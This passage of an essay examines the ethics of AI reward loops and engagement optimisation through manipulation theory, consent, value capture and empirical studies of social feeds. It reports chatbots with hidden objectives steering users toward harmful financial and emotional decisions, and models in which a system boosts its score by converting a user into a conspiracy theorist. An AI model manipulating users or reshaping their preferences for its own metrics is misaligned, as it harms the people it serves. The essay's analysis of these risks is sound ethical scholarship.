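| Noggle | Depends on the developer's aim | Depends on the developer's aim | Depends on the developer's aim |
| Sunstein | Manipulation to the extent that timing replaces reflection | Still manipulation to that extent | May be manipulation, but consent justifies it |
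| Carroll and colleagues | Probably manipulation, especially if harmful | Unclear without assent | Persuasion |

The accounts differ most over a sincere developer who says nothing, whom Noggle might acquit and Susser and colleagues might not. They also leave open who is responsible for tactics a system discovers by itself. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which chatbots with hidden objectives steered users towards harmful financial and emotional decisions, even without instructions about which tactics to use. The Stanford encyclopedia entry considers several answers, including that an algorithm's influence counts as manipulation if its designer took too little care to prevent manipulative methods. This answer fits the claim-checking assistant, because a developer who trains it to increase checks and never looks at which moments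 it has learned to exploit is at least negligent.

### Whether a good end excuses the means

Sunstein's reply to commentators, *Manipulation, Welfare, and Dignity*, separates what manipulation is from what is wrong with it and when it is justified. Few philosophers think it is always wrong. Noggle's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of an interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. A common view is that manipulation normally counts against an action but can be outweighed.

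Another of the entry's examples is closer to a well-meant reward loop. A woman has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, so a friend manipulates her into keeping to her decision. It seems plausible that the friend did the right thing overall, but that another way would have been better. A well-meaning developer usually has another way, which is to tell users about the rewards and ask whether they want them. If disclosed rewards work nearly as well, the developer's good aim doesn't justify secrecy. If they work much worse, the extra benefit of secret rewards comes from users' ignorance, and the developer has to explain why more fact-checking justifies keeping users ignorant.

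The philosopher Shlomo Cohen, whose work the entry discusses, thinks manipulation is not typically bad, because it includes the small reassurances that make social life bearable. A kind word after a tedious check might be harmless in the same way. That defence is weaker for a system that tests thousands of kind words to find which change behaviour most.

Pointing out that no design is neutral doesn't help much either. The encyclopedia gives the example of a man on his way to a job interview in a crowded underground train. He can't avoid bumping into people, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival candidate out of the door just before it closes. Similarly, an assistant must respond somehow when a user finishes a check, but that doesn't entitle its developer to search for the response she is least able to resist. Laukkonen and colleagues, who want AI to promote flourishing, warn that their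 approach could turn into paternalism if a system hides its values, pushes users towards a narrow set of them and defends the pressure as benevolent.

### When the user knows about the reward

Sunstein concludes that consent can justify manipulation but transparency cannot. He imagines an alcoholic who asks his wife to help him stop drinking by any technique she can think of, including manipulation. A notice on a screen only gives the user a chance to object, which is not the same as asking to be manipulated.

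Susser and colleagues also doubt that notices are enough, because a person needs to understand who is influencing her, how and why. A short notice leaves out too much of this, and a thorough one overwhelms her. People also stop paying attention to technology that they use every day, so they can stop noticing an influence they once understood. An adaptive assistant adds another difficulty, because its developer can announce that it will learn when to praise each user but can't say in advance what it will learn about her.

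A user who fully understands how a reward works may still respond to it. Many gamblers know that a slot machine pays out unpredictably and that its makers want them to keep playing, but they play anyway. In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), 34 people read eleven conversational scenarios, each with one manipulative and one neutral chatbot reply. They often missed flattery and politeness, or took them for normal chatbot behaviour. When participants did recognise manipulation, most resisted it, but a smaller group accepted or even preferred it because they found it comforting, convenient or entertaining. The study was small, and judging a written scenario is different from living with an assistant for months, but it does show that people can recognise manipulation without rejecting it. Someone who recognises flattery and continues to accept it may be making a considered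 choice or giving in to temptation, depending partly on which desires she wants to have.

### Moral enhancement and the freedom to do wrong

Bioethicists had a similar argument about drugs and genes. In *The Perils of Cognitive Enhancement and the Urgent Imperative to Enhance the Moral Character of Humanity* (2008), Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued that technology was giving ever smaller groups the power to do catastrophic harm, while human moral feeling had evolved for life in small communities and extended poorly to strangers. They thought moral education worked too slowly, and wanted research into biomedical ways of strengthening altruism and the sense of justice. They saw strong reasons to make such methods compulsory if safe ones appeared, because the people who most needed them would be the least inclined to use them.

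The bioethicist John Harris, who supported many other kinds of human enhancement, replied in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2011). His central idea came from Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God makes humans able to stand but free to fall. Harris argued that an act is virtuous only if the person could have done otherwise, so a treatment that made wrongdoing impossible would remove the point of doing right. He preferred education and better reasoning.

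Persson and Savulescu answered that stronger altruism need not remove choice. Some people are naturally more altruistic than others, and nobody thinks they are less free. In *Moral Enhancement, Freedom, and the God Machine* (2012), they also imagined a machine that monitors everyone's thoughts and changes a person's intention only when they are about to do something gravely immoral, such as murder. They conceded that the machine would take away the freedom to do such things, but argued that freedom is one value among several and that preventing terrible acts could justify the loss.

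Harris's objection has much less force against the claim-checking assistant than against the God Machine or the altered drives that Faggella imagines, because a badge leaves users free to share any falsehood. Harris's preference for reasoning is still relevant, since someone who checks claims for praise has gained a motive without necessarily understanding why accuracy matters. Persson and Savulescu's case for compulsion raises a practical problem, which is that people who share many falsehoods may be especially unlikely to switch on a claim-checker. An opt-in version faces the fewest ethical objections but may reach those who need it least. That is a reason to turn rewards on by default, though a much weaker one than the threat of catastrophe that Persson and Savulescu had in mind.

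### Value capture

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a danger that requires no secrecy or bad intentions. His *Value Capture* (2024) considers people with rich and subtle values who enter a setting that offers a simplified version of those values, often a number. Value capture happens when the simplified version takes over their reasoning about what to do. For example, someone buys a fitness tracker to become healthier and ends up caring about step counts, or a scholar who wanted to understand the world begins to chase citations. *How Twitter Gamifies Communication* (2021) makes a related argument about likes, retweets and follower counts. People talk to inform, comfort, joke or think aloud, but the platform scores all of it by popularity.

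The claim-checking assistant could drift towards trivial claims because its training reward counts checks. In value capture, the user's goal changes too. She began by wanting to know whether a vaccine was safe, and now she wants to reach 50 checks by Sunday. A better training reward for the assistant would not necessarily restore her original goal. If the app scored her accuracy instead, she might come to care about the score and avoid any question she might get wrong.

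Nguyen worries about simple scores attached to things that matter outside games. He accepts such scores within games, where players adopt an artificial goal temporarily. One objection is that simple measures are useful because rich values are vague. It is easier to act on "check one claim before sharing" than on "be better informed", and a person who walks more because of a step count may well be healthier. Nguyen's answer is that people who adopt such measures hand over part of the work of shaping their values to an institution, whose measures must be easy to collect and compare across many people. The assistant has this problem too, because it personalises the timing of its praise but counts the same thing for everyone. Nguyen's argument does not establish how often value capture happens, and a user who reviews her goals now and then might avoid it.

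### Teachers, parents and prizes

Defenders can reply that people have long used rewards to shape one another's motives. Parents praise children for telling the truth, teachers hand out gold stars, and prizes draw scientists towards particular problems. A definition of manipulation that included all of these would be implausibly broad.

The relationship between the giver and the recipient of a reward explains some of the difference. Sunstein observes that parents manipulate young children all the time, and that children have a weaker objection than adults because they are less able to judge their own interests. A developer does not have a parent's authority over adult users. Scientific prizes also influence adults, but a prize committee typically publishes its rules, offers everyone the same reward and lets scientists decide whether it is worth pursuing.

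Teachers are a better comparison, since a good teacher adapts praise to each pupil and rarely explains it. But a teacher has perhaps 30 pupils and limited knowledge of each, and the pupils can tell each other how they are treated. Susser and colleagues quote the philosopher Joel Rudinow, who observed in 1978 that people hide their weaknesses, so few others know them well enough to exploit them. Susser and colleagues argue that data collection has removed this obstacle. One of their examples is a 2017 newspaper report that internal Facebook documents described an ability to detect when teenagers felt insecure. Facebook said that it had never used the information to target advertisements at them. An assistant that tests rewards on each user could find such weaknesses without building a profile.

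Privacy and scale make mistakes harder to correct. Carroll and colleagues cite the legal scholar Lauren Willis's warning that companies which personalise their messages produce so many versions that they may be unable to monitor them all or recover them later. A user can't easily discover that her rewards are unusual if everyone sees different ones. A mistake in the answers the assistant accepts also pushes millions of people in the same direction, far more than the one class misled by a teacher with strange ideas about truth.

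Software can also be more transparent than a teacher. A developer can record every reward, publish the rules and let outsiders test the system, which nobody can do with a teacher's tone of voice. It would be fair to compare the rewards from an assistant run this way to prizes and gold stars. The comparison is weaker for Dopamine Labs, because the whole class can see a gold star being given, while Combs himself described the company's adjustments as nearly subliminal.

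## The case for leaving the goal to the user

Many objections to the claim-checking assistant weaken if the user chose the goal herself, but the developer still has to find out what she wants. Suppose she turns the rewards on in January and is ignoring them by March. Her behaviour suggests that she doesn't care much about checking claims, but if asked, she might say that she still wants to and keeps failing to. People who agree that the user should set the goal disagree about whether to go by her behaviour or her answer.

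### What behaviour reveals

Economists call the preferences people show through their choices "revealed preferences". The argument for relying on them is that people return to what helps them and drop what doesn't, so a company learns more by watching them than by deciding what they ought to want. Nir Eyal, the author of *Hooked*, thinks this also protects people from harmful habits. In an interview that Faggella quotes in his Emerj essay, Eyal points out that Apple and Google offer features that help people use their products less. He thinks the companies added these features because they make the products better, not because of altruism or political pressure.

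This argument treats users as competent adults and counts deleting an app as a choice. But it works only if users notice the harm, trace it to the product and have an alternative. Eyal's contrast with traditional news companies also weakens his case. He says they have never told viewers to stop watching and spend time with their families, yet they compete for customers too. Apple sells devices, so it loses little when owners spend less time on their phones, while a news channel that sells advertising loses money when viewers switch off. But Google also sells advertising, so the source of revenue can't fully explain the difference.

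### What people endorse on reflection

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known account of the alternative in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as share a shocking post. A second-order desire is a desire about one's own desires, such as wanting to want to concentrate on one's work (an example from MIT OpenCourseWare). A person who wants a particular desire to move her to act has what Frankfurt calls a second-order volition. His unwilling addict wants both to take the drug and to abstain, and wants to act on the desire to abstain. A "wanton" addict has the same conflict but doesn't care which desire he acts on.

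On this account, a reward loop could make someone freer. A user who has an urge to share a post, but wishes she were someone who checks first, resembles the unwilling addict, and praise for checking strengthens the desire she wants to act on. The praise does not make a user freer in this way if she has no wish to become a checker. If the badges keep a user on her phone past midnight when she wishes she wanted to sleep, the loop has created a new desire that she would rather not have.

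Frankfurt also cared about how a person's will comes to match her second-order volitions. In a passage that Pomona College quotes, he writes that someone can feel a lack of freedom when they realise that the match is "not his own doing but only a happy chance". A user might feel this way if she discovered that a hidden loop had improved her habits, but if she had chosen to turn the rewards on, she could regard the improvement as partly her own work.

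Laukkonen and colleagues similarly distinguish consented guidance from technocratic imposition. Guidance is consented if users have asked an AI system to help them act, from moment to moment, on their own higher-order goals. It becomes technocratic imposition if someone else sets or enforces those goals. Some people may want a system that only follows instructions, while others should be able to choose one that supports their long-term development. Laukkonen and colleagues want communities as well as individuals to have this choice. But if a school votes to turn on the claim-checking rewards for everyone, the pupils who voted against them receive guidance that only the community consented to.

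Users' considered opinions are harder to observe than their behaviour, so a developer may be tempted to guess them. But a developer who assumes that users would approve if they thought the matter through is again choosing the goal for them. Consent that users have actually given is worth much more than consent the developer assumes they would give.

### Contracts with oneself

A commitment contract lets people act on such an opinion by agreeing in advance to lose something if they fail to do what they now intend. In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) tested one with 2,000 smokers in the Philippines. Staff from a local bank approached smokers in the street and offered 781 of them, chosen at random, a savings account that paid no interest and allowed no withdrawals for six months. After the six months, those who had opened an account took a urine test for nicotine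 and a substance the body makes from it. Those who passed got their money back, and the bank gave everyone else's deposits to charity.

A collector also visited most clients each week to pick up a deposit. This made the contract a reward loop that the smoker had chosen. The visit prompted a deposit, and the growing balance rewarded it. One woman who quit said that watching her savings increase had encouraged her. Smokers also risked losing the money, a penalty that a badge doesn't have.

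Eighty-three people signed, or 11 per cent of those offered the contract. By the end, the average signer had about 550 pesos ($11) at stake, roughly what they would have spent on cigarettes in those six months. Signers were more likely than decliners to say that they wanted to stop immediately (29 against 16 per cent) and that they would quit within six months (74 against 48 per cent). Judged by their cigarette purchases, the signers preferred to smoke, but signing the contract showed that they also wanted to quit. Behaviour can therefore be evidence of what people want on reflection, if they get the chance to act on it.

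At six months, 29 signers passed the test and 54 failed. Giné and colleagues put more weight on a surprise test at 12 months, when nobody had money at stake. Smokers who received the offer, including those who declined it, were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than a control group, of whom about 9 to 15 per cent passed. The ranges reflect different assumptions about people who never took the test. The effect is large for such a cheap programme, but the standard errors are about half its size, so the true effect could be close to zero. Of the 29 signers who passed at six months, only 14 passed again at 12 months.

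The trial can't separate the effect of the money from that of the weekly visits. Two of the three clients the researchers later interviewed thought they would have quit eventually anyway. Karlan was also president of stickK.com, a company offering commitment contracts. Still, the trial shows that some people will pay to restrain their future selves, and suggests that this helps a few of them. But 89 per cent declined the offer, so an opt-in scheme can miss most people.

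The contract made abuse less likely because smokers chose their own stakes and the bank gained nothing from forfeited deposits. Smokers who failed lost an average of 277 pesos, while those who succeeded had saved about 1,080. Giné and colleagues suggest that other providers might cover their costs from forfeited deposits, but those providers would then profit when their customers failed.

### When a system produces the consent

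The smoking contract had a fixed goal, and a change in the smoker's attitude to cigarettes did not affect the urine test. An adaptive AI system is harder to judge because it may change the preferences its user judges it by. The user's consent might then seem to justify the system, even though the system could have produced that consent.

Training methods usually treat human preferences as fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) instead models preferences that an AI system's actions can change. The value of each step is R_θ(s, a, s′), where a is the system's action, s and s′ are the situations before and after it, and θ is the person's state of mind, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's score is the sum of these values over all steps. Because θ can change between steps, somebody has to decide which θ to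 use when calculating the score.

In their example, an AI system can either leave Bob alone or show him conspiracy theories, which turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Bob now values each showing at −100, but once converted he values it at +100. Suppose leaving him alone scores 0 and the system scores each step by Bob's values at the time. Showing him theories scores −100 over one step, −100 + 100 = 0 over two, and −100 + 100 + 100 = +100 over three. Over three or more steps, converting Bob scores higher than leaving him alone, and he sincerely approves of the result.

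Other ways of choosing θ have problems of their own:

| Whose judgement counts | What the system does to Bob | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Bob at each moment | Converts him if it has at least three steps | His later approval outweighs his objection |
| Bob at the end | Converts him even if it has one step | His objection doesn't count at all |
| Bob at the start | Leaves him alone | If he had started as a conspiracy theorist, it would keep him one even if he changed his mind |
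| Every Bob he could become | Leaves him alone | It also rules out help to which any possible Bob would object |

Carroll and colleagues compare eight such rules, including these four. Each either risks rewarding unwanted influence or makes the system so cautious that it often does nothing. Judging by the person's original wishes seems the safest choice, but its characteristic failure, which they call "reward lock-in", is that the system holds people to preferences they may have good reason to abandon.

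They also point out that a different story with the same numbers can make the influence look desirable. Suppose a user finds checking claims tedious at first (−100) and later loves it (+100). Many people would call that education. Her later approval can't be what makes it education, since Bob approves just as strongly.

Frankfurt's theory has trouble here too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002), strict versions of this kind of theory count an addict as autonomous if she doesn't object to her addiction, wherever her higher-order attitudes came from. Frankfurt revised his view several times, partly because critics asked why second-order desires should have authority unless third-order desires endorsed them, and so on without end. *Notes to Personal Autonomy* reports that he eventually appealed to satisfaction, meaning an absence of restlessness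 or resistance towards one's motives. That stops the regress, but a successful reward loop might produce this kind of satisfaction.

Other philosophers, including John Christman and Alfred Mele, ask whether a person can still evaluate her motives by her own reasoning. If indoctrination has removed her ability to question her attitudes, her "programmers" govern her even if she is content. By this standard, a developer should find out whether a keen claim-checker can still question whether the checking is worth her time. This is a better test than her approval, though according to the encyclopedia such accounts are incomplete until they explain why some influences corrupt reasoning and others don't.

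Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't directly represent wishes about how one's preferences should change. For example, a user might want to care more about accuracy, but not want an app to make her care by making her anxious. If a developer asked her about such wishes before starting the rewards, the rewards would at least not have shaped her answer. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, because people often manage to help one another acceptably without a theory that settles every case.

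### How far ahead users must plan

Users can also influence the system by ignoring what they don't want. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, calculates how much foresight users need to do this. In his model, a deliberate part of the mind decides whether to engage with an item, and an impulsive part decides for how long. The algorithm optimises for long engagement. In one of his examples, a music service user wants calm music while working but gets drawn in by a favourite singer.

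Let r(b) be the value of the calm music to her and r(a) the lower value of the singer. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight she gives to the next interaction relative to the present one. If she accepts the singer every time, she gets r(a)/(1 − γ) in total. If she refuses once and the algorithm then switches to calm music, she gets nothing now and γr(b)/(1 − γ) afterwards. Refusing is worth it only if γ is greater than r(a)/r(b), which Shirali restates as a minimum planning horizon:

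1/(1 − γ) > r(b)/(r(b) − r(a))

If the calm music is worth 10 and the singer 8, she must plan more than 5 interactions ahead; if the singer is worth 9.5, she must plan more than 20. These thresholds apply when users like her are too few to change what the algorithm offers by default. A user who doesn't plan that far ahead accepts the singer every time, and the algorithm in effect trains her to serve its goal. This is a problem for Eyal's argument, because a company that judges by her behaviour will conclude that it is giving her what she wants.

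A button for showing disinterest would help, even if pressing it took some effort, because she could tell the algorithm what she wants without refusing the singer every time. If pressing it counts as a loss of 1 for her and the singer holds her attention twice as long as the calm music, the thresholds fall from 5 to 3.5 and from 20 to 12.5. These results come from a mathematical model, not from observations of users. Shirali assumes that users know what each item is worth to them and that their interests stay fixed during a session, so the model leaves out people like Bob. Even under these favourable assumptions, users must plan ahead to protect themselves, and many may not.

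### A duty of loyalty

If users can't reliably protect themselves, the developer might owe them protection. Lange (2026) argues in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* that developers of AI assistants that people use over long periods are fiduciaries. A fiduciary, such as a trustee, exercises judgement over another person's important interests and must put those interests first. To have this duty, the developer must have undertaken to act for the user as well as having power over them, since employers have power over employees without being their fiduciaries. Lange argues that developers undertake to act for users by designing an assistant that seems attentive and concerned and invites users to rely on it.

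The duty of loyalty forbids a developer from letting its interest in engagement shape the assistant against the user's interests. Lange holds that a conflict of interest breaches this duty even if nobody suffers. A trustee who invests a client's money in a venture she personally profits from has done wrong even if the venture succeeds, because the client could not rely on her judgement. On this view, a developer that tunes the assistant's praise to increase retention can't defend itself by showing that users are happy.

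According to Lange, training on feedback that tracks users' benefit creates no conflict. Satisfaction ratings are an imperfect proxy, so relying on them is at first a question of competence, but it becomes disloyal if the developer leaves a known fault uncorrected because fixing it would reduce engagement. Measures tied to retention or revenue create a direct conflict. The developer must eliminate the conflict if it can, and otherwise neutralise it, for example by separating the team responsible for engagement from the team that designs the assistant's behaviour. If it can do neither, it must stop the conflicted activity. Lange thinks neutralising will be difficult because engagement is often closely tied to what the system is trained to increase.

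A separate duty of good faith applies to developers with better motives. Lange imagines a developer that makes its assistant challenge users more often for their own good, even though it expects engagement to fall, and that announces the change and explains its reasons. He still considers this a breach, because people who signed up for the original assistant did not authorise the developer to change it to fit its own idea of how they should live. By the same reasoning, a company could launch a new app that rewards fact-checking, but could not impose those rewards on people already using its assistant for something else. Lange makes exceptions for changes that the law requires or that prevent abuse.

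In 2019, the legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen objected to an earlier proposal to treat digital platforms in general as fiduciaries. According to Lange, they argued that the platforms' business has a built-in conflict of interest, that such duties would be hard to enforce at scale, and that the label might displace stronger measures. Lange replies that his proposal covers only long-term AI assistants, requires changes inside companies and should supplement regulation. The narrower scope makes the duty easier to define, but a company that makes its money from engagement would still have to police itself against its own financial interest. Lange admits that developers might adopt some of his measures, claim to have complied and leave the conflict in place.

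Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel, who study law and economics, dispute the basis of this argument, holding that fiduciary duties are just the contract terms the parties would have chosen if they had bargained. On that view, a company could argue that users who accepted its terms of service had agreed to weaker duties. Lange doesn't try to settle the dispute, but notes that fiduciary law has often held people to their undertakings even when a contract disclaimed them.

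A developer that wants to be loyal to Bob also has to choose between his present and future wishes. Lange recognises that someone has to judge whether a user's preference is sound or impaired, and he would have independent reviewers with no commercial interest check the developer's judgement. The reviewers would face the same choice, but they would not earn more if Bob became a conspiracy theorist.

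## Does engagement show what people value?

A developer that judges its product by engagement assumes that people spend their time on what they value. Eyal thinks this is roughly right, while Shirali's music listener shows how the assumption could fail. The best evidence on how often it fails comes from feeds, because researchers have compared what people do on them with what they say they want, and have paid tens of thousands of people to stop using them for a while.

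### Two feeds with the same engagement

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a platform that wants to make its users happy but can observe only what they do. The paper introduces the model with the example of a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host might conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, when the guest was hoping someone would take it away. Refilling the bowl would have been fine if it had held salad.

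In the model, as in Shirali's, an impulsive system and a deliberate system share control of each user. After every item, there is a probability p that the impulsive system takes her straight to the next one, without any thought of stopping. Otherwise the deliberate system decides, and the model treats its judgement as what she really wants. Each item costs her W, the value of what she could have done with the time. While she is interested, an item is worth v to her on average, and after each one she stays interested with probability q. Once her interest ends, further items are worth nothing to her, but impulse may keep her there. On average,

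items per session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value per session = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Suppose W is 0.5. On an interesting feed, v is 1.5, q is 0.9 and impulse plays no part. The user sees 10 items on average, each worth 1 more than W, so the session is worth +10. On a compulsive feed, nothing interests her (v and q are both 0), but impulse continues the session with probability 0.9. She again sees 10 items on average, so a platform that counts items cannot tell the two feeds apart, but each item is now worth 0.5 less than W and the session is worth −5.

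Now suppose the owner of the interesting feed tries to improve it, and the only available changes make it more "moreish", which is the paper's word for a high p:

| Probability that impulse continues the session | Items per session | Value of the session |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | +10 |
| 0.8 | 14 | +8 |
| 0.9 | 19 | +5.5 |
| 0.95 | 29 | +0.5 |
| 0.96 | 0, because she stops visiting | 0 (a visit would be worth −2) |

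The owner sees engagement nearly triple and then collapse. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, with changes of this kind, the level of p that maximises engagement leaves the user with no benefit. They liken the collapse to people who use a platform heavily and then go "cold turkey". Engagement is a good guide for other changes, such as making items more worthwhile, which makes sessions both longer and more valuable.

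The user in this model looks ahead, so she would never open the compulsive feed. Real people might open it because they underestimate how long they will stay. The feed might also begin with something they want, such as a message from a friend with a net value of +5. The nine items that follow would then reduce the net value of the visit to +0.5, but the visit would still be worthwhile. Or staying away might be even worse than going, if everyone they know is there.

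### What Twitter users said they wanted

One way to find out whether people value what a feed shows them is to ask them. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm ranked highest and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, including on whether they wanted to see tweets like each one when they used Twitter.

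On users' stated preferences, the algorithm's choices scored only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the most recent tweets, and the political tweets it chose scored 0.18 standard deviations lower. (A standard deviation measures how widely answers are spread around their average, and researchers often call an effect of 0.2 small.) Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, so for political tweets, engagement and stated preferences conflicted.

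Anger may explain part of the gap. The political tweets that the algorithm chose expressed more anger than the recent ones (by 0.75 standard deviations) and made readers angrier (by 0.37 standard deviations). But across all topics, the algorithm's choices also made people slightly happier, so it was not simply selecting whatever upset them.

Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed of the ten tweets each person had rated highest. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but mainly because it dropped tweets from the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. The simulation had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, half of them picked by the engagement algorithm, so a real platform might find civil tweets from opponents that people would welcome. Still, giving people what they ask for could mean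 they hear less from people who disagree with them.

Survey answers also have weaknesses. Someone may say she wants fewer celebrity posts because she thinks a serious person would say so. Rating 20 tweets in a row is also unlike ordinary scrolling, and the participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general.

### How much use comes from poor self-control

People's attempts to limit their own use provide evidence that doesn't depend on their opinions of individual posts. For *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song recruited about 2,000 American adults in 2020 and installed an app on their phones that recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Some participants could also use the app to set daily time limits, which they usually couldn't override immediately. Nobody paid them to set limits, but 78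 per cent set limits that restricted their use and kept those limits until the final weeks. Having the option reduced use by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over 12 weeks.

A separate random group received $2.50 for every hour they cut from their app use over three weeks, and they cut it by 56 minutes a day. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, they still used the apps for 19 minutes a day less than the control group, and in the following three weeks for 12 minutes less. This suggests that use is partly habit, so an evening of unwanted scrolling makes later scrolling more likely.

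Allcott and colleagues used these results in an economic model to estimate that self-control problems, amplified by habit, caused 31 per cent of use, or 48 minutes a day. The 22 minutes come directly from the experiment, while the rest depends on assumptions about how habits build up and fade. The surveys also guided people through choosing limits that matched their ideal use, and offering limits without this guidance would probably have had a smaller effect. However, weighting the sample to resemble the American population raised the estimate.

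Participants underestimated their own future use of the apps by about 6 minutes a day, or 4 per cent, even after a reminder of their recent use. That error is too small to explain why anyone would keep opening a feed that leaves them much worse off.

Participants also differed widely from the average. In *Digital addiction*, a policy brief on the same experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) estimate that self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22 per cent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent. Most people, then, would keep most of their use even with perfect self-control. But a company that trains a system on total minutes gives disproportionate weight to its heaviest users, who may include many of the people who least want to be using its product.

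### The dispute over the word "addiction"

Whether any of this counts as addiction depends on the definition. The *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders*, the main US reference for psychiatric diagnosis, lists gambling disorder but not social media addiction. The World Health Organization recognises a disorder for video games. Economists usually define addiction more broadly, as a combination of habit and self-control problems, and by that definition the experiment found addiction in many people.

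The economists' definition is useful because researchers can measure both parts of it. But it sets no minimum level of harm, so it covers someone who would like to watch 15 minutes less YouTube a day and doesn't quite manage it. Gambling disorder, by contrast, involves persisting despite harmful consequences. Kleinberg and colleagues also distinguish moreishness from addiction, because in formal models of addiction, past consumption changes how much a person gains from consuming or suffers from going without.

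A questionnaire can make addiction look more or less common depending on which signs it counts. In the same policy brief, 84 per cent of participants often or always had at least one sign of what the researchers classed as moderate addiction. These signs included checking the phone on waking and using it to relax before sleep, which many contented people do. Forty-one per cent reported at least one of the more serious signs, such as losing sleep or trying and failing to cut down. Yet only 19 per cent thought their smartphone made their life worse. The label "addictive" also matters in law, since a verdict in March 2026 held Meta and Google liable for designing addictive platforms. But developers deciding what to measure would learn more from the minutes that people try and fail to cut than from whether the use is labelled addiction.

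### What happens when people leave

If much of the time on a feed were worthless, people should feel better without it. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of this, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 American presidential election. A randomly chosen 27 per cent could earn $150 by staying off the platform for six weeks, and the others could earn $25 by staying off for the first week. Everyone then reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious during the previous four weeks.

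Leaving Facebook improved an index of these answers by 0.060 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th to about the 52nd percentile. Leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041, but that result was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they tested. A sceptical article in Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, emphasised this point. For comparison, the average psychological intervention in one review of many trials improved emotional state by 0.27 standard deviations.

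These small effects count against the view that feeds make most users miserable, but they don't show that the time was well spent. People who left Facebook spent most of the time they saved on other apps, and people who left Instagram spent all of it that way. The experiment therefore compared Instagram with other apps, and provides little evidence about what would happen if people spent the time with friends or asleep. It also tested what happens when one person leaves and everyone else stays.

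There is also strong evidence that people value these products. The 2026 policy brief estimates that overuse caused by self-control problems costs American social media users about $20 billion a year, or roughly $80 each. It also cites estimates that a single platform gives its American users benefits worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year. Researchers estimate these benefits by asking people how much they would have to be paid to give the product up. On that evidence, people can overuse a product and still be much better off for having it.

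### Products that users wish did not exist

Those figures rest on an unstated assumption, which *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024) tests. If someone demands $50 to leave TikTok, part of the $50 may be compensation for being the only one of her friends who isn't there, a disadvantage that TikTok itself created.

In 2023 they asked more than 1,000 American college students to put a price on four weeks without TikTok or Instagram. Each student first considered leaving alone. They then considered leaving when the researchers had also offered to pay the other participating students at their university to leave. Finally, they said whether they would want everyone's accounts deactivated together, their own included, and what they would pay or demand for it. The researchers said that they would carry out the mass deactivation if they could recruit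 two-thirds of the students at a university. The answers of active users were:

| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment demanded to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment demanded to leave when others were also asked to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Average amount they would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
| Share who would be better off if nobody had the product | 60% | 46% |

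Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. In the worked example, a student might find the compulsive feed worth −5 but staying away worth −8 while her friends are using it. She uses it, and her visits look like evidence that she likes it. Students most often gave fear of missing out as their reason for staying. Better self-control wouldn't help them leave, because using the product is the sensible choice while everyone else is using it.

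The students could have been expressing a general dislike of technology companies or of people staring at phones. To check, the researchers repeated the experiment with navigation apps and found that users were glad those apps existed. Some participants may have doubted that the mass deactivation would happen, but those who considered it more likely placed even less value on the platforms' existence. A bigger limitation is that the students were predicting their feelings, and nobody has yet deactivated TikTok across a campus to test those predictions. College students may also suffer more from missing out than older users do.

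This affects well-meant reward loops too. If classmates could see each other's fact-checking badges, a pupil might keep checking claims only because she would be embarrassed to have no badges, and her school would mistake this for enthusiasm.

### Facebook's points for meaningful interaction

In January 2018 Facebook tried to replace a crude measure of engagement with one closer to what people value. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, announced that the News Feed would favour posts that led to interaction between friends and family, and said he expected time on the site to fall. He cited research suggesting that watching videos passively was worse for well-being than interacting with other people. The company also wanted to reverse a decline in comments and other interactions, according to internal documents described in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and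 Horwitz, 2021), an investigation for *The Wall Street Journal*.

Facebook measured success by giving points for engagement. A like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned 5, and a significant comment, message or reshare earned 30, with adjustments for how the people involved knew one another. Before those adjustments, a post with 200 likes earned 200 points and a post with 20 significant comments earned 600, whether the commenters were pleased or angry.

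As Zuckerberg had predicted, time on the site fell. The decline in comments slowed, and tests showed that the number of people using Facebook each day mostly rose. But when the company's data scientists surveyed users that summer, many felt that their feeds had become worse. People did find posts from close friends more meaningful, but the researchers concluded that the harm from favouring comments and reshares outweighed this benefit. One Polish political party estimated that the change had led it to increase the share of its posts that were negative from 50 to 80 per cent.

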